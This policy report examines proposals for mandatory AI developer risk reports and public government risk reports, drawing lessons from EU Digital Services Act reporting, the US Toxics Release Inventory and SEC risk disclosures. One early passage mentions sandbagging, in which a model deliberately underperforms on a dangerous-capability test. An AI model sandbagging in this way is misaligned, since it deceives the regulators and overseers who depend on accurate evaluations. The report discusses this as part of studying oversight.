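# Mandatory Yearly Risk Reports from AI Developers and a Yearly Public Government Report on AI Risk

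## What developers would file and what the government would publish

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test those models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, but much of what they learn stays inside the company unless they choose to publish it. Under a two-step reporting system, each developer would regularly file a developer risk report with a regulator, setting out the risks of its models, the evidence for its judgement and the safeguards in place. A government body would then compare the filings and, once a year, publish a public risk report on what it has learned about AI risk across the industry.

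A government could require filings without publishing a report, but the filings would then stay private. It could also publish a report without requiring filings, relying only on what companies have already released and any testing of its own. The European Union does both for very large online platforms, so its reports are the fullest working example. California has adopted a partial version for AI.

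### From a test result to a line in a public report

In a hypothetical test, a developer's security team asks ten people with ordinary programming skills to break into a replica of a company network with help from a new model. Seven succeed, compared with one of ten similar people working without the model. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) includes results of this kind in its list of what developers could report: evidence that a model can find software flaws and turn them into working attacks, write malware, or carry out phishing.

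A developer could truthfully report that it had found no evidence of danger even if its model is dangerous. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to writing such filings, raises the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

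Staff then have to turn the team's result into a document that the company will sign. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, the voluntary rulebook of the company that makes the Claude models, in-house specialists draft the risk report, colleagues check it for weak methods and gaps in the evidence, and the chief executive and a designated officer give final approval. A process like this can weaken the finding without anyone lying. "Seven in ten against one in ten" becomes "substantial help to novices in one test environment", and then "some help". Each edit has a reasonable justification, since ten people is a small sample and a replica isn't a real network.

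Anthropic tried an unusual check on this problem for its August 2026 risk report. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company gave one of its own models access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The resulting review begins with a disclosure of the conflict of interest, but it is no substitute for a review by an outsider.

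If the law requires only a summary, the regulator may get the conclusion without the method. Delaney and colleagues want a technical annex with the prompts, the scoring criteria and the scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps), so that other people can repeat the test. They also ask developers to explain any evidence they leave out, so that outsiders can tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment.

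The agency needs people who can understand the file. Kolt and colleagues say a receiving agency needs good information security, technical competence, the resources and authority to act, and independence. They describe this combination as a new "muscle" that governments have yet to develop. But expertise alone won't make different developers' findings comparable. Suppose a second developer tested its model with professional hackers, and a third counted how many known flaws its model could exploit by itself. The agency would then have three findings about cyberattacks with no common measure.

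More detail would be lost at publication, because the agency can't print instructions for breaking into networks and the developer will want to protect its trade secrets. Removing the company's name may not help much, because Kolt and colleagues point out that readers can sometimes infer the developer from the tests described, and few companies work at the frontier. The published report might say only, "Several developers reported that their models make cyberattacks easier for less skilled people." That would be true whether the model got two novices in ten into the network or all ten, and readers couldn't tell whether the danger had grown since the year before. California's yearly state report on incidents couldn't include even that sentence, because the California Legislature, in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), limited the report to anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety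 incidents, and a test on a replica network isn't one.

Private and public versions of risk reports already differ. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR had a version with five passages that Anthropic removed from the public one. The number of passages doesn't show how much they mattered.

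Some of this loss of detail is good. Delaney and colleagues recommend a separate confidential annex on how a company guards against its own staff, since a malicious employee could use the details as a guide. For the hypothetical cyber finding, the public report should omit the attack method but keep the size of the effect, including how many people got in with the model, how many got in without it, and how that compares with last year's models.

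### Four documents that people confuse with it

Developers already produce several kinds of document about AI risk, and their names are easy to confuse. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) is a compliance guide to a state law that takes effect in January 2027. It lists the safety framework, the transparency report, the incident report and regular summaries of risk from internal use as distinct requirements, and advises companies to track them separately. The summaries most closely resemble a developer risk report.

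A safety framework is a standing rulebook in which a developer describes how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a stated level of danger. The Washington think tank CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) and found some version of the obligation to have such a framework in every one. A company can have an excellent framework and still have a dangerous model. In the invented case, the framework would contain the rule, perhaps that a model able to get novices into a defended network needs tighter access controls, but not the seven-in-ten result.

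The result might well appear in a transparency report, the public document, often called a "system card" or "model card", that a developer issues with a new model. But these reports can come late or not at all, because developers use their models internally before releasing them and may never release some. Delaney and colleagues give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattack, which Anthropic used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. People who relied on release documents would have learned nothing about the model during those weeks. Anthropic has also committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, regardless of what it releases in between, and to covering its riskiest internal models along with its public ones.

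An incident report is a notice that something has gone wrong, due within hours or days. New York generally allows 72 hours. A criminal's use of the model to shut down a hospital might trigger such a notice, but seven break-ins on a replica network ordinarily would not, because they harm nobody. Records of past harm are therefore a poor substitute for risk reports. Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024 that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, held more than 2,000 reports of harm but did not track anticipated risks, vulnerabilities or near misses. Such a collection would leave out the test result in the invented case.

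In an independent audit, an outside body with access to the developer's records examines whether the developer complied with its duties or whether its claims are sound. Anthropic's policy separates these checks. About once a year, a third party is to check whether the company followed its own procedures, and under certain conditions other reviewers comment on the reasoning and evidence in a risk report. A developer could pass the procedural check even if its risk report reached the wrong conclusion. Legislators have not settled how much outside scrutiny to require. CSIS found that Illinois had made third-party evaluation compulsory, while California only asks developers to disclose how much they used it.

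### The case for making developers report

Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators have often been caught off guard because the developers of frontier models know much more than governments about what those models can do. Their example is the European Union's AI Act, whose early drafts did not deal with foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) at all. Aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology, and financial regulators get privileged access to new products, but nothing comparable existed for frontier AI when the group wrote. Two of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, and Kolt did his part of the work there, so the argument comes partly from inside the industry.

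The proposal sends different information to different readers, because they need it for different things.

The government would receive the most information, including safety test results and details that nobody else gets, such as descriptions of current and upcoming training runs, the hardware involved and the location of the data centres. Officials could use this to decide what to regulate and how. They could also respond to individual findings; for example, national security experts who learn of a new cyber capability might ask for further tests before the model spreads.

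Other developers would learn about risks, harms and safeguards, but not about how a competitor trains its models. A company that read about the seven-in-ten result could run the same test on its own model and tighten its safeguards. Kolt and colleagues add the condition that only developers that contribute information receive any.

Independent experts in universities and civil society would see roughly the same information as the participating developers. They would advise officials and companies, including on what the government should ask for.

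This list does not include the general public. The 2024 framework covers only trusted recipients who can keep sensitive material secure, so it supports requiring developers to file reports with the government far more directly than it supports a public government report. One argument for the public report comes from California's legislators, who found that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". Without such a report, voters and journalists would also have no way to judge whether the government is doing anything sensible with the filings.

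Kolt and colleagues sketch both voluntary and compulsory reporting without choosing between them. One obstacle they describe is a fairly clear reason to make reporting compulsory. A developer that discloses its problems risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, so it will hesitate unless its competitors must disclose theirs too. For a voluntary scheme, they suggest that developers pay a bond and earn it back by participating in good faith. A law could instead require every developer to report, punish negligent or deliberate misreporting, and shield companies from liability for what they disclose. The liability shield would also weaken the incentive not to test.

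The paper argues from other industries and from common sense, and does not measure whether reporting makes anyone safer. More recent work treats the lack of evidence as the reason to begin with disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which writing rules too early may lock in measures that don't work, while writing them too late leaves people exposed. Reporting duties are a way to act in the meantime, and they produce some of the evidence that later rules would need.

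Developers may fill their filings with wording that would fit any model, and Delaney and colleagues observe that the laws of California and New York give developers wide discretion over the contents. A regulator's archive of dangerous capabilities and trade secrets would be an attractive target for thieves and rivals. Testing and paperwork also take skilled staff away from other work, although *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies already assess risk when planning a large training run, so sharing the assessment would add little work. Finally, a yearly report may describe models that developers have already replaced. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found even a one-month lag long.

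How serious these doubts are depends on the design, and the designs in law and in practice differ a good deal. Four questions bring out the differences:

- Who must file? A law can catch every company above a computing threshold or only the richest of them, and it can include or ignore models that a company uses only internally.
- What must the filing contain? The answer may be a short summary in the developer's own words, or test results with enough method for someone else to repeat the work.
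- Who checks it? Possible checkers include the regulator's own staff, an outside auditor and other experts. In some systems nobody checks unless a complaint arrives.
- What does the public see? Readers may get each company's filing with passages blacked out, an anonymous summary of the whole industry, or nothing.

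## The European Union's yearly reports on large online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest social networks, online shops, app stores, pornography sites and search engines to assess their own risks every year, and it requires regulators to publish a yearly report on the results. The rules set out who must file, what they must write, who checks it and what the public sees. European regulators have completed this yearly cycle twice. Because the law is about platforms, it covers AI through features such as feed algorithms, chatbots and image generators. Companies that develop AI models have separate duties under the Union's AI Act.

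### From the company's assessment to the regulators' report

These rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, or a tenth of the population. In its latest report, the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, lists 25 such services, including Facebook, TikTok, YouTube, Booking.com, Temu, Google Maps and Wikipedia. Audience size determines who files, so a small site full of vile content does not have to.

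Article 34 of the Act tells each company to identify, analyse and assess its systemic risks, meaning risks that arise from the service's design, from the way it works or from people's use of it. The Act sorts them into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as free expression, privacy and the rights of the child
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
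- harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, along with gender-based violence

Companies must assess "actual or foreseeable" effects every year, and also before they launch a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" safeguards against the risks they find.

Social media companies generally rate each risk twice. Ann-Kathrin Watolla's *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, describes the inherent rating as how severe and probable the harm would be without safeguards, and the residual rating as the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The gap between the two is therefore the company's own estimate of how much its safeguards reduce the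 risk.

Under Article 37, an outside organisation then audits the company's compliance. A month after receiving the audit report, the company must publish an account of what it has done about the auditors' recommendations. It sends the whole file to the European Commission and the national regulator in the country where it has its European base.

Article 42 lets a company remove confidential information, and details that could endanger security or users, from the public version of its assessment, as long as regulators receive the full text and the reasons for the cuts. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, published its 2025 assessment in a file labeled "Redacted". Open Terms Archive, an independent project, saves every published version of these assessments so that people can spot later edits and see which companies haven't published.

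Last comes the yearly report that Article 35(2) requires from the Board, in cooperation with the Commission. With Google as the example, the two rounds so far ran like this:

| Step | 2024 filings | 2025 filings |
|---|---|---|
| Date on Google's risk assessment | 28 August 2024 | 28 August 2025 |
| Platforms publish their assessments | November 2024 | November 2025 |
| The Board's reporting period ends | 16 February 2025 | 16 February 2026 |
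| The Board publishes its report | 18 November 2025 | 1 July 2026 |

In *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024), the DSA Observatory calculated that the Board's first report could appear in mid-February 2025 at the earliest. It appeared nine months after that date. In 2026 the Board cut the delay between the end of the reporting period and publication to four and a half months. Google's assessment was still ten months old by then, and the Board's 2026 report also includes older material, quoted from assessments that Snapchat and the pornography site Stripchat wrote for 2024. The age of the information may not matter much for risks such as counterfeit goods, but it would for AI models.

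### What the Board has to write and what it wrote

Article 35(2) requires the Board to identify and assess the "most prominent and recurrent" systemic risks, in the Union as a whole and in the member states, and to set out best practices for reducing them. On a plain reading, this requires judgement about which risks matter most and which safeguards work best.

The November 2025 report was 48 pages long, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*. It drew on sources including academic research, submissions from outside groups and the platforms' first published risk assessments. Researchers at the Knight-Georgetown Institute counted nineteen services that released theirs in late 2024. One of the outside groups, the children's rights network Eurochild, later announced that the regulators had used its material on minors. The Board listed the risks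 in the same order as Article 34. The Commission's announcement, which PubAffairs Bruxelles reposted as *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, highlighted mental health, the protection of minors and new technologies such as generative AI.

Mark Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, read the EU report as a recap of what companies and outside groups had already said in public. Much of what he highlighted concerns the algorithms that choose what people see in their feeds, which both companies and campaigners suspected of promoting harmful content because it keeps people engaged. On automated moderation, the Board concluded that AI could be both a risk factor and a safeguard, which is true but gives platforms very little help in deciding how far to rely on AI.

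The Board listed the safeguards that companies and campaigners described, without judging whether they worked. It expressly declined to call any of them best practice, or even good practice. Some readers still thought the Board had approved the companies' safeguards. Agence Europe reported that the Board considered them effective, and Poland's communications regulator, UKE, wrote of "a set of effective measures" in *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025). A regulator that publishes a long list of safeguards without assessing them should probably expect people to take the list as an endorsement.

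The report of July 2026 is longer, and the Board describes its sources in more detail. It used companies' risk assessments, audit reports and replies to the auditors, as well as platforms' public advertising archives and the database in which they explain why they removed a post. It also used studies commissioned by the regulators, university research, and submissions from national authorities and civil society groups. One of these, the Irish charity Women's Aid's *Submission to the European Commission* (2026), responded to a request for any information "suitable for identifying and assessing systemic risks". The Board writes that it "relied on the best available information and current scientific insights". It included risks that no company had reported if several independent experts supported them.

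According to its list of sources, the Board consulted "the published versions" of both the risk assessments and the audits, so the joint report doesn't draw on the confidential parts of the filings. This is odd, because the Commission and the regulator in each company's home country have the complete files. The Board doesn't explain the choice, but a likely reason is that many of its members don't have the full files. Tech Policy Press pointed out in 2024, in *What to Do with the Long-Awaited DSA Systemic Risk Assessments*, that regulators in countries without a large platform would first see the assessments when they were published.

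This would be a bigger problem in AI. A journalist can learn a good deal about TikTok by opening the app and looking at what it recommends to a thirteen-year-old. Nobody outside a frontier developer can examine a model that the company uses only internally, so a public report written without the confidential filings would contain very little about it.

The European Board for Digital Services sorts the risks under sixteen headings, which range from illegal products and terrorist content to election interference, fake reviews and compulsive use. Nearly every heading has a summary, a box on factors that make the risk worse, and a box of quotations. Twelve of the fifteen boxes on aggravating factors have an entry on AI. Some of these entries are vague, but others describe specific problems, such as forged reviews, fake celebrity endorsements for investment scams, and apps that undress people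 in photographs. One quotation is from Democracy Reporting International, a group that works on elections, which found that several chatbots gave false information about candidates and voting rules when people asked ordinary questions.

The Board names companies mostly in quotations, where it gives the page number of the filing. In its own summaries, it usually refers to "some providers" or "providers and CSOs" (civil society organisations). For example, it reports that Temu thinks some of its sellers outside the Union may not know European product law, but it doesn't say how many other online shops share this concern.

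It doesn't rank the risks either, and it states that the order of its examples implies no "ranking of importance". It describes financial scams and harm to minors as "amongst the most prominent and recurrent" risks, but the chapter containing all sixteen headings is titled "The most prominent and recurrent systemic risks identified", so the phrase does little to distinguish those two from the rest.

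The chapter has no figures for how often a harm occurred or how many people it reached, and no breakdown by country. The Board says it is describing risks and gives no overview of those that "would have materialised". The most prominent percentages in the report are from an opinion poll, in which 93 per cent of Europeans supported action to protect minors from social media's effects on their mental health. This result is useful to a politician who wants to act, but it doesn't show which platforms are cause for concern.

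The Board does not assess whether the safeguards work, and it again refuses to call any of them best or even good practice. It writes that nothing in the report should count as "constituting an assessment or evaluation of compliance", and that the text is "without prejudice to any current or future investigations, enforcement actions, or formal findings". It also warns that a safeguard on its list may be popular because it is cheap or easy to run, and that a company may mention one without applying it properly. Its example is the screen-time tool, which several companies offer and which may or may not reduce screen time.

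In 2025 the Board listed the safeguards in the order of Article 35. In 2026 it also sorted many of them by type of service, with separate sections for social media, marketplaces, pornography sites and search engines. Its special theme changed from fundamental rights, particularly free expression, to the protection of minors. The Board also decided that the two lists of safeguards should be read together, and left out some of the 2025 entries to make room for new ones. This makes the reports worse as a record, because if a safeguard is missing in 2026, a reader can't tell whether companies abandoned it or the Board chose not to repeat it.

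### One risk, from the filing to the public report

In its 2024 filings, Meta rated the risk of child sexual abuse material on Facebook and on Instagram before and after safeguards. Watolla collected the ratings from the published versions, along with those for two other kinds of illegal content. A higher tier means more risk.

| Risk | Facebook, before | Facebook, after | Instagram, before | Instagram, after |
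|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Hate speech | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Violations of intellectual property | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Meta evidently thought that child abuse material was a worse problem on Facebook than on Instagram before safeguards, and that its safeguards brought both down to the same level. A regulator could ask which safeguards did that and how Meta measured the effect. It is also strange that child abuse material and pirated films ended up in the same tier on Facebook after safeguards.

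The Board's 2025 report covered the period in which Meta filed these ratings. In the passage that Scott quotes, the Board writes that providers had reported grooming, sexual blackmail and a risk of users coming across illegal material that presents children sexually or encourages their abuse. The passage leaves out Meta's name, the ratings and the claimed improvement. Readers learn only that child abuse material is a risk on large platforms, which was already known.

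The ratings call for caution because Meta assigned them to itself and other companies use different scales. Watolla compared the social media filings and found that Snapchat graded severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and LinkedIn, TikTok and X on five, while Google used no scale. The companies also consider different factors. TikTok looks at how many people a harm affects, how far it spreads through society, what kind of harm it is and who suffers it. Google looks at how far the harm extends and whether it can be undone. The Board therefore couldn't have ranked the companies by their scores, but it could have printed each company's rating next to that company's method and shown a year later whether the rating had changed.

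The 2026 report is better on harm to minors, partly because the European Board for Digital Services had more than the platforms' filings to work with. TikTok's 2025 assessment, as the Board quotes it, lists possible effects on younger users' mental well-being, including "extended use of the Platform", social comparison, dangerous challenges, and content that is fine occasionally but a problem when a child sees it repeatedly. TikTok adds that the effects could depend on the individual's circumstances or choices. The Board's summary is more critical than TikTok's own assessment. Its heading for the risk TikTok calls "extended use" is "compulsive or addiction-like behaviour", and it reports that civil society groups attributed this behaviour to endless feeds, autoplay, disruptive notifications and highly personalised recommendations.

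The quotation boxes also preserve some of the useful detail in the filings. Facebook told regulators that people who trade in abuse material use innocent-looking code words such as "chicken soup", move conversations to other sites, and come back under new accounts after Facebook blocks them. Another platform's safety team could act on that information. Google also ranked some risks. Of the risks to minors that it reviewed, it considered the biggest to be children below the minimum age getting access to services. The Board prints Google's conclusion, but doesn't say whether other companies reached the same one or whether the regulators agree.

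The Board again refers to "some providers" when it describes safeguards for minors. Some make teenagers' accounts more private by default, some let parents supervise an account, and some have switched off autoplay for minors. The Board doesn't say which apps have these safeguards or whether the safeguards have made children safer.

### The critics and the Board's answer

Watolla's main complaint about the 2025 report is that the Board compiled information when it should have assessed it. She gives several examples, most of which are sound.

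The Board rarely said which source a claim came from. For example, it extended the section on elections and public security to cover attacks on public figures and false information during crises because several platforms and civil society groups had reported such risks, but it didn't name the platforms or groups. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether the problem was specific to one type of service, such as short-video apps, or common to every large service.

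The Board also noted that some risks probably differ from country to country but, Watolla writes, never returned to the subject, even though Article 35(2) calls for it. It listed safeguards without discussing whether they were reasonable, proportionate or effective. Its list left out crisis protocols, which are plans for responding quickly to an emergency, although LinkedIn, TikTok and X all described them and the Board itself had warned about false information in crises.

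One of her objections looks like a misreading. She argues that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised and so ignored foreseeable ones. She cites the Board's statement that it gives no overview of "risks that would have materialised", which seems to mean the opposite. In the 2026 report, the same statement follows a passage distinguishing a risk of harm from harm that actually occurs, which makes clear that the Board is leaving out the harm that occurred. This is arguably a more serious omission than the one she alleges, because Article 34 covers actual effects as well as foreseeable ones, and without information on actual effects nobody can check how good the previous year's warnings were.

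In *From first to second iteration* (2026), Liberties and EPD, two organisations that work on civil liberties and democracy, compared the platforms' own first and second rounds of published filings on elections and public debate. They assessed whether each company examined its own design as a source of risk, how broadly it understood public debate, whether outsiders could verify its safeguards, and how open it was about the staff and outside groups involved. They found little progress. On verifiable safeguards, they graded Meta "very weak" and Google and LinkedIn "weak". Facebook's and Instagram's reports were nearly identical, although the two services have different users and problems.

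These grades are the judgement of two advocacy groups, and another reader might be kinder, but the observation behind them is easier to check. The companies named many safeguards but gave no baseline figures or measurable outcomes, so readers could not work out how much any safeguard had achieved. The companies also tended to blame "bad actors" for misusing a neutral service, and spent much less effort on examining whether their own feeds make things worse.

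Liberties and EPD think that the Board's 2025 report largely adopted this view. They also worry that companies will take the Board's refusal to set standards as a sign that small procedural improvements are enough. That may happen, but it can't explain why the second round of filings was so much like the first. Google and LinkedIn dated their 2025 assessments August 2025, and the Board didn't publish its report until November. Companies on that calendar could not have drawn on a Board report until their summer 2026 filings.

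Scott attributes the Board's caution to politics. When the first report came out, the Commission was facing pressure at home to deregulate and accusations from the United States government that the Act amounts to censorship. He reads the Board's repeated assurances about free speech as a rebuttal to those accusations. The Board would presumably reply that free expression is one of the rights it must consider under Article 34. Still, any government body that has to publish a yearly verdict on powerful foreign companies could face similar pressure.

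The closest thing to an official response to these criticisms is the 2026 report, published about three months after Watolla's paper. In it, the European Board for Digital Services defends its treatment of best practices by saying that the Act is "still at an early stage of its implementation". The Board expects the evidence in future reports to improve as researchers gain access to platforms' data under Article 40. The new sections for different types of service partly do what Watolla wanted, though her paper may not have prompted them. Her complaint about untraceable claims applies almost as well to the 2026 summaries as to those of 2025.

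The Board's hardest problem is probably that its report could interfere with enforcement. The Commission had opened nine investigations under the Act by the time of the first report, according to Agence Europe. If the Board wrote that a company's safeguards had failed while the Commission was still investigating that company, the company's lawyers could argue that the regulators had prejudged the case. Keeping verdicts out of the yearly report avoids this.

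But it also gives companies a reason to be less frank. According to Scott, some of the Commission's investigations concern risks that companies had highlighted in their yearly assessments. A company that openly describes a failing safeguard may therefore be helping to build the case against it. Writing in generalities is safer, since the Board won't grade the filing and will probably attribute its contents only to "some providers". The auditors could make up for this by exposing weak assessments, but the Board's 2026 chapter on risks reports no audit findings, even though the audits are on its list of sources.

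The Board writes that future editions will use the Commission's enforcement actions and evidence from outside groups to identify which safeguards count as best practice. The yearly report would then pass on verdicts from finished cases. This would be slow, because the Board would have to wait for the Commission to finish. The Board had already raised the prospect of including best practices in later editions in 2025, but the 2026 edition included none.

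## Toxic releases, company risk factors and bank stress tests

European regulators have completed their yearly cycle only twice, so nobody can yet measure whether their reports change what companies do. Researchers have studied three reporting systems in the United States for much longer. Factories report how much toxic waste they release, publicly traded companies describe the risks to their business, and the largest banks give the Federal Reserve data it uses to estimate their losses in a hypothetical recession.

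Much of this research is about whether investors reacted to the information. The usual method is an event study, in which the researcher estimates how a company's shares would normally have moved on the day of a report, given what the rest of the market did, and subtracts that from the actual movement to get the abnormal return. A large abnormal return suggests that the report contained something investors didn't already know, but it doesn't show that the report made anyone safer.

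### Toxic waste in pounds

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Until then the United States had no national record of what its factories released. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the inventory. EPA's *Factors to Consider When Using Toxics Release Inventory Data* (2025) explains that a factory must file if it is in a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, and in one year makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or uses more than 10,000 pounds of it in some other way. Some chemicals have much lower thresholds, such as a tenth of a gram for dioxins.

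By 1 July each year, the factory sends in a form for each listed chemical above the threshold. The form gives how many pounds went into the air, water and land, and how many the factory recycled, treated, burned for energy or shipped elsewhere. The factory doesn't have to measure anything for the inventory. If it has no suitable measurements, it makes a "reasonable estimate", for example by comparing how much of a chemical came in with how much went out in the product. A senior manager certifies that the estimates are reasonable, and EPA can fine a factory that breaks the rules.

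EPA staff also query suspicious forms before they write the yearly analysis. They have picked out factories with the biggest changes since the previous year, the biggest releases to air or water, and low or zero air releases of chemicals that evaporate easily. This seems a sensible use of a small staff, and it works only because the forms contain numbers.

The public can look up any factory by name. EPA also adds the figures together in its National Analysis. For 2023, EPA counted 21,669 facilities and 3.3 billion pounds of releases. About two-thirds of that was land disposal, largely from metal mining.

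The first public release, in June 1989, gave researchers an unusually clean test because investors had never seen such figures before. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that the more pollution a company reported, the more likely print journalists were to write about it. It also found statistically significant negative abnormal returns for shareholders in the reporting companies, which lost an average of $4.1 million each in stock value on the day the figures came out.

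That is strong evidence that the figures were new to investors, but weaker evidence about later years, when investors already had a baseline and only changes could surprise them. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) compared three highly polluting industries and found that the market's reaction to the data differed among them.

House buyers reacted too, though only very close to the worst polluters. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland used a 1998 rule change that added several heavily polluting industries to the inventory, with the first data appearing in 2000. After news coverage of the data, sale prices fell for homes within half a mile of facilities that reported more than 100 tons of emissions. Residents presumably already knew that they lived near a big plant, but they learned from the data how much it emitted.

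In both cases, the people who acted on the government's data seem to have learned some of it from journalists. *Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) studied 25,523 plants between 1998 and 2009 and found that plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions. A public risk report may therefore need interested reporters as well as good data to prompt action.

#### Whether the factories' numbers were true

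Investors can react to a false number as readily as to a true one. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with the chemical concentrations that EPA monitors measured. Large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in the measured concentrations.

Marchi and Hamilton also checked the first digits of the reported numbers. According to Benford's law, in many sets of figures that range widely in size, the share of numbers beginning with the digit *d* is close to log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30 per cent begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with a 9. People who guess or invent numbers tend to produce a different pattern. Marchi and Hamilton expected the factories' reports to follow the law wherever the first digits of the monitor readings showed a similar decline from 1 to 9. The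 reports for lead and nitric acid didn't follow it, and Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

This test can't separate lying from lazy estimating, and a careful liar could pass it. Other researchers later applied Benford's law to the inventory's release and disposal data and found no sign of widespread errors or manipulation. The lead figures may also have become more accurate. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) looked at reports from before and after 2001, when a new rule tightened EPA's oversight of lead. The rule cut the reporting threshold to 100 pounds because, EPA explains, lead stays in the environment for a long time and builds up in living things.

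The comparison with the monitors is more useful for AI than the digit test, because factories don't control the monitors. A regulator that receives a developer's test results has no similar independent check unless someone else can test the same model. If the developer uses the model only internally, it would have to give that person access.

#### Whether publication reduced pollution

Reported releases fell by 54 per cent over 25 years while the economy grew by 75 per cent, according to EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis*. EPA calls public disclosure a "strong incentive" for factories to improve. That may be right, but the totals alone can't prove it, since many of the same releases are also subject to permits under other environmental laws. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a 2005 Census Bureau working paper on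 oil refineries, described the effect as "commonly believed" and noted that most existing studies were of share prices.

Air releases from all reporting facilities fell by 245 million pounds between 2014 and 2023, and releases from electric utilities fell by more than half that amount. But among power stations, only those that burn coal or oil have to report. If a station closes or switches to gas, its releases disappear from the inventory, and the owner may have acted because gas was cheap rather than because the published figures were embarrassing.

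The inventory's great strength is that readers can use its data to dispute the publisher's account. When the 2023 analysis came out in August 2025, EPA (2025) announced the long fall in releases since 1998. Borst (2025), in *EPA*, an article for E&E News, reported that releases had risen by 2 per cent in a year and by about 10 per cent since 2021. The data supported both statements. Some of the recent rise could come from changes in who reports, because natural gas processing plants joined only in 2022. EPA leaves them out of its ten-year chart for that reason. Readers could not have disputed the European Board's 2026 report in this way, because its chapter on risks has no figures for how often any harm occurred.

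The raw data also reaches the public well before the analysis. Factories filed their 2023 figures by 1 July 2024, EPA released the dataset that October, and the National Analysis followed ten months later. The next year's filings were online by November 2025, but EPA's *Current Status and Planned Updates of TRI Tools* gives no date for the next analysis. An agency that publishes filings as they come in can keep the public informed even if its own report is slow.

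#### Pounds and danger

A pound of lead is the same quantity in every state and every year, but EPA warns that the amounts released "are not an indicator of risks to human health", because the danger depends on how toxic a chemical is, where it goes and how many people it reaches. A small release of one chemical can be worse than a large release of another. EPA has a separate model that converts pounds into scores for screening risks, but the model's public tool still used 2022 data after EPA had posted the 2024 filings.

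A related EPA programme on toxic air pollution shows what can happen to this second step. For more than two decades, the agency published estimates of the extra cancer risk from polluted air alongside the pollution data. Darya Minovi, a researcher at the Union of Concerned Scientists, used the estimates for a 2023 map of plants that sterilise medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. Mulkey (2026) reports in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* that more than 14 million people lived within five miles of a facility emitting the gas, and that the estimates allowed Minovi to identify 23 sterilisation plants that definitely raised the cancer risk.

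EPA left those estimates out of its latest release. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cancer Risk Is Still There, Even If the Data Isn't* (2026), EPA published the data in April 2026 after a year's delay, and the release was the first in nearly 25 years to contain only the raw figures. If a law on AI reporting requires an agency to publish data but leaves the assessment to its discretion, the agency could also end up publishing the data alone.

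Several features of the inventory could carry over to AI fairly easily. Developers could fill in a fixed form under their own names, signed by a senior officer, and the regulator could query the largest changes. The regulator could also add items to the form, such as newly discovered dangerous abilities, without a new law each time. EPA already does this with PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. A 2020 law requires it to add new PFAS to the inventory every year, and National Law Review's *EPA Adds PFHxS-Na to Toxics Release Inventory* (2026) describes the February 2026 addition.

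It would also need some protection against pressure to shorten the form. In December 2006 EPA let more factories file a simpler certificate instead of the detailed report, to save them work. *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*, a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, criticised the change, and Congress reversed it in 2009.

Toxic releases can be reported in pounds, but AI risk has no equivalent unit. A developer could count the people who broke into a replica network with a model's help, as in the invented test with seven successes in ten, but that count depends on the network, the people and the time they had. The same result from another developer might mean something different. Models also improve, as chemicals do not, so next year's model may make this year's test too easy to be worth running.

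### Risks in the company's own words

Companies can describe risks in words when there is no unit to measure them. Since 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has required public companies to do this in Item 1A of the annual report they file on Form 10-K. There, a company describes the main factors that make its shares a risky investment, but it doesn't have to say how likely any of them is.

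Lawyers have good reason to list every risk in a company's annual report. Shareholders may sue if the company omits a risk that later comes true, and American law gives some protection to forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. This encourages companies to say too much. The European system has almost the opposite effect, encouraging platforms to say too little because admitting to a risk may draw an investigation. Under both systems, companies find it easiest to describe risks in general terms.

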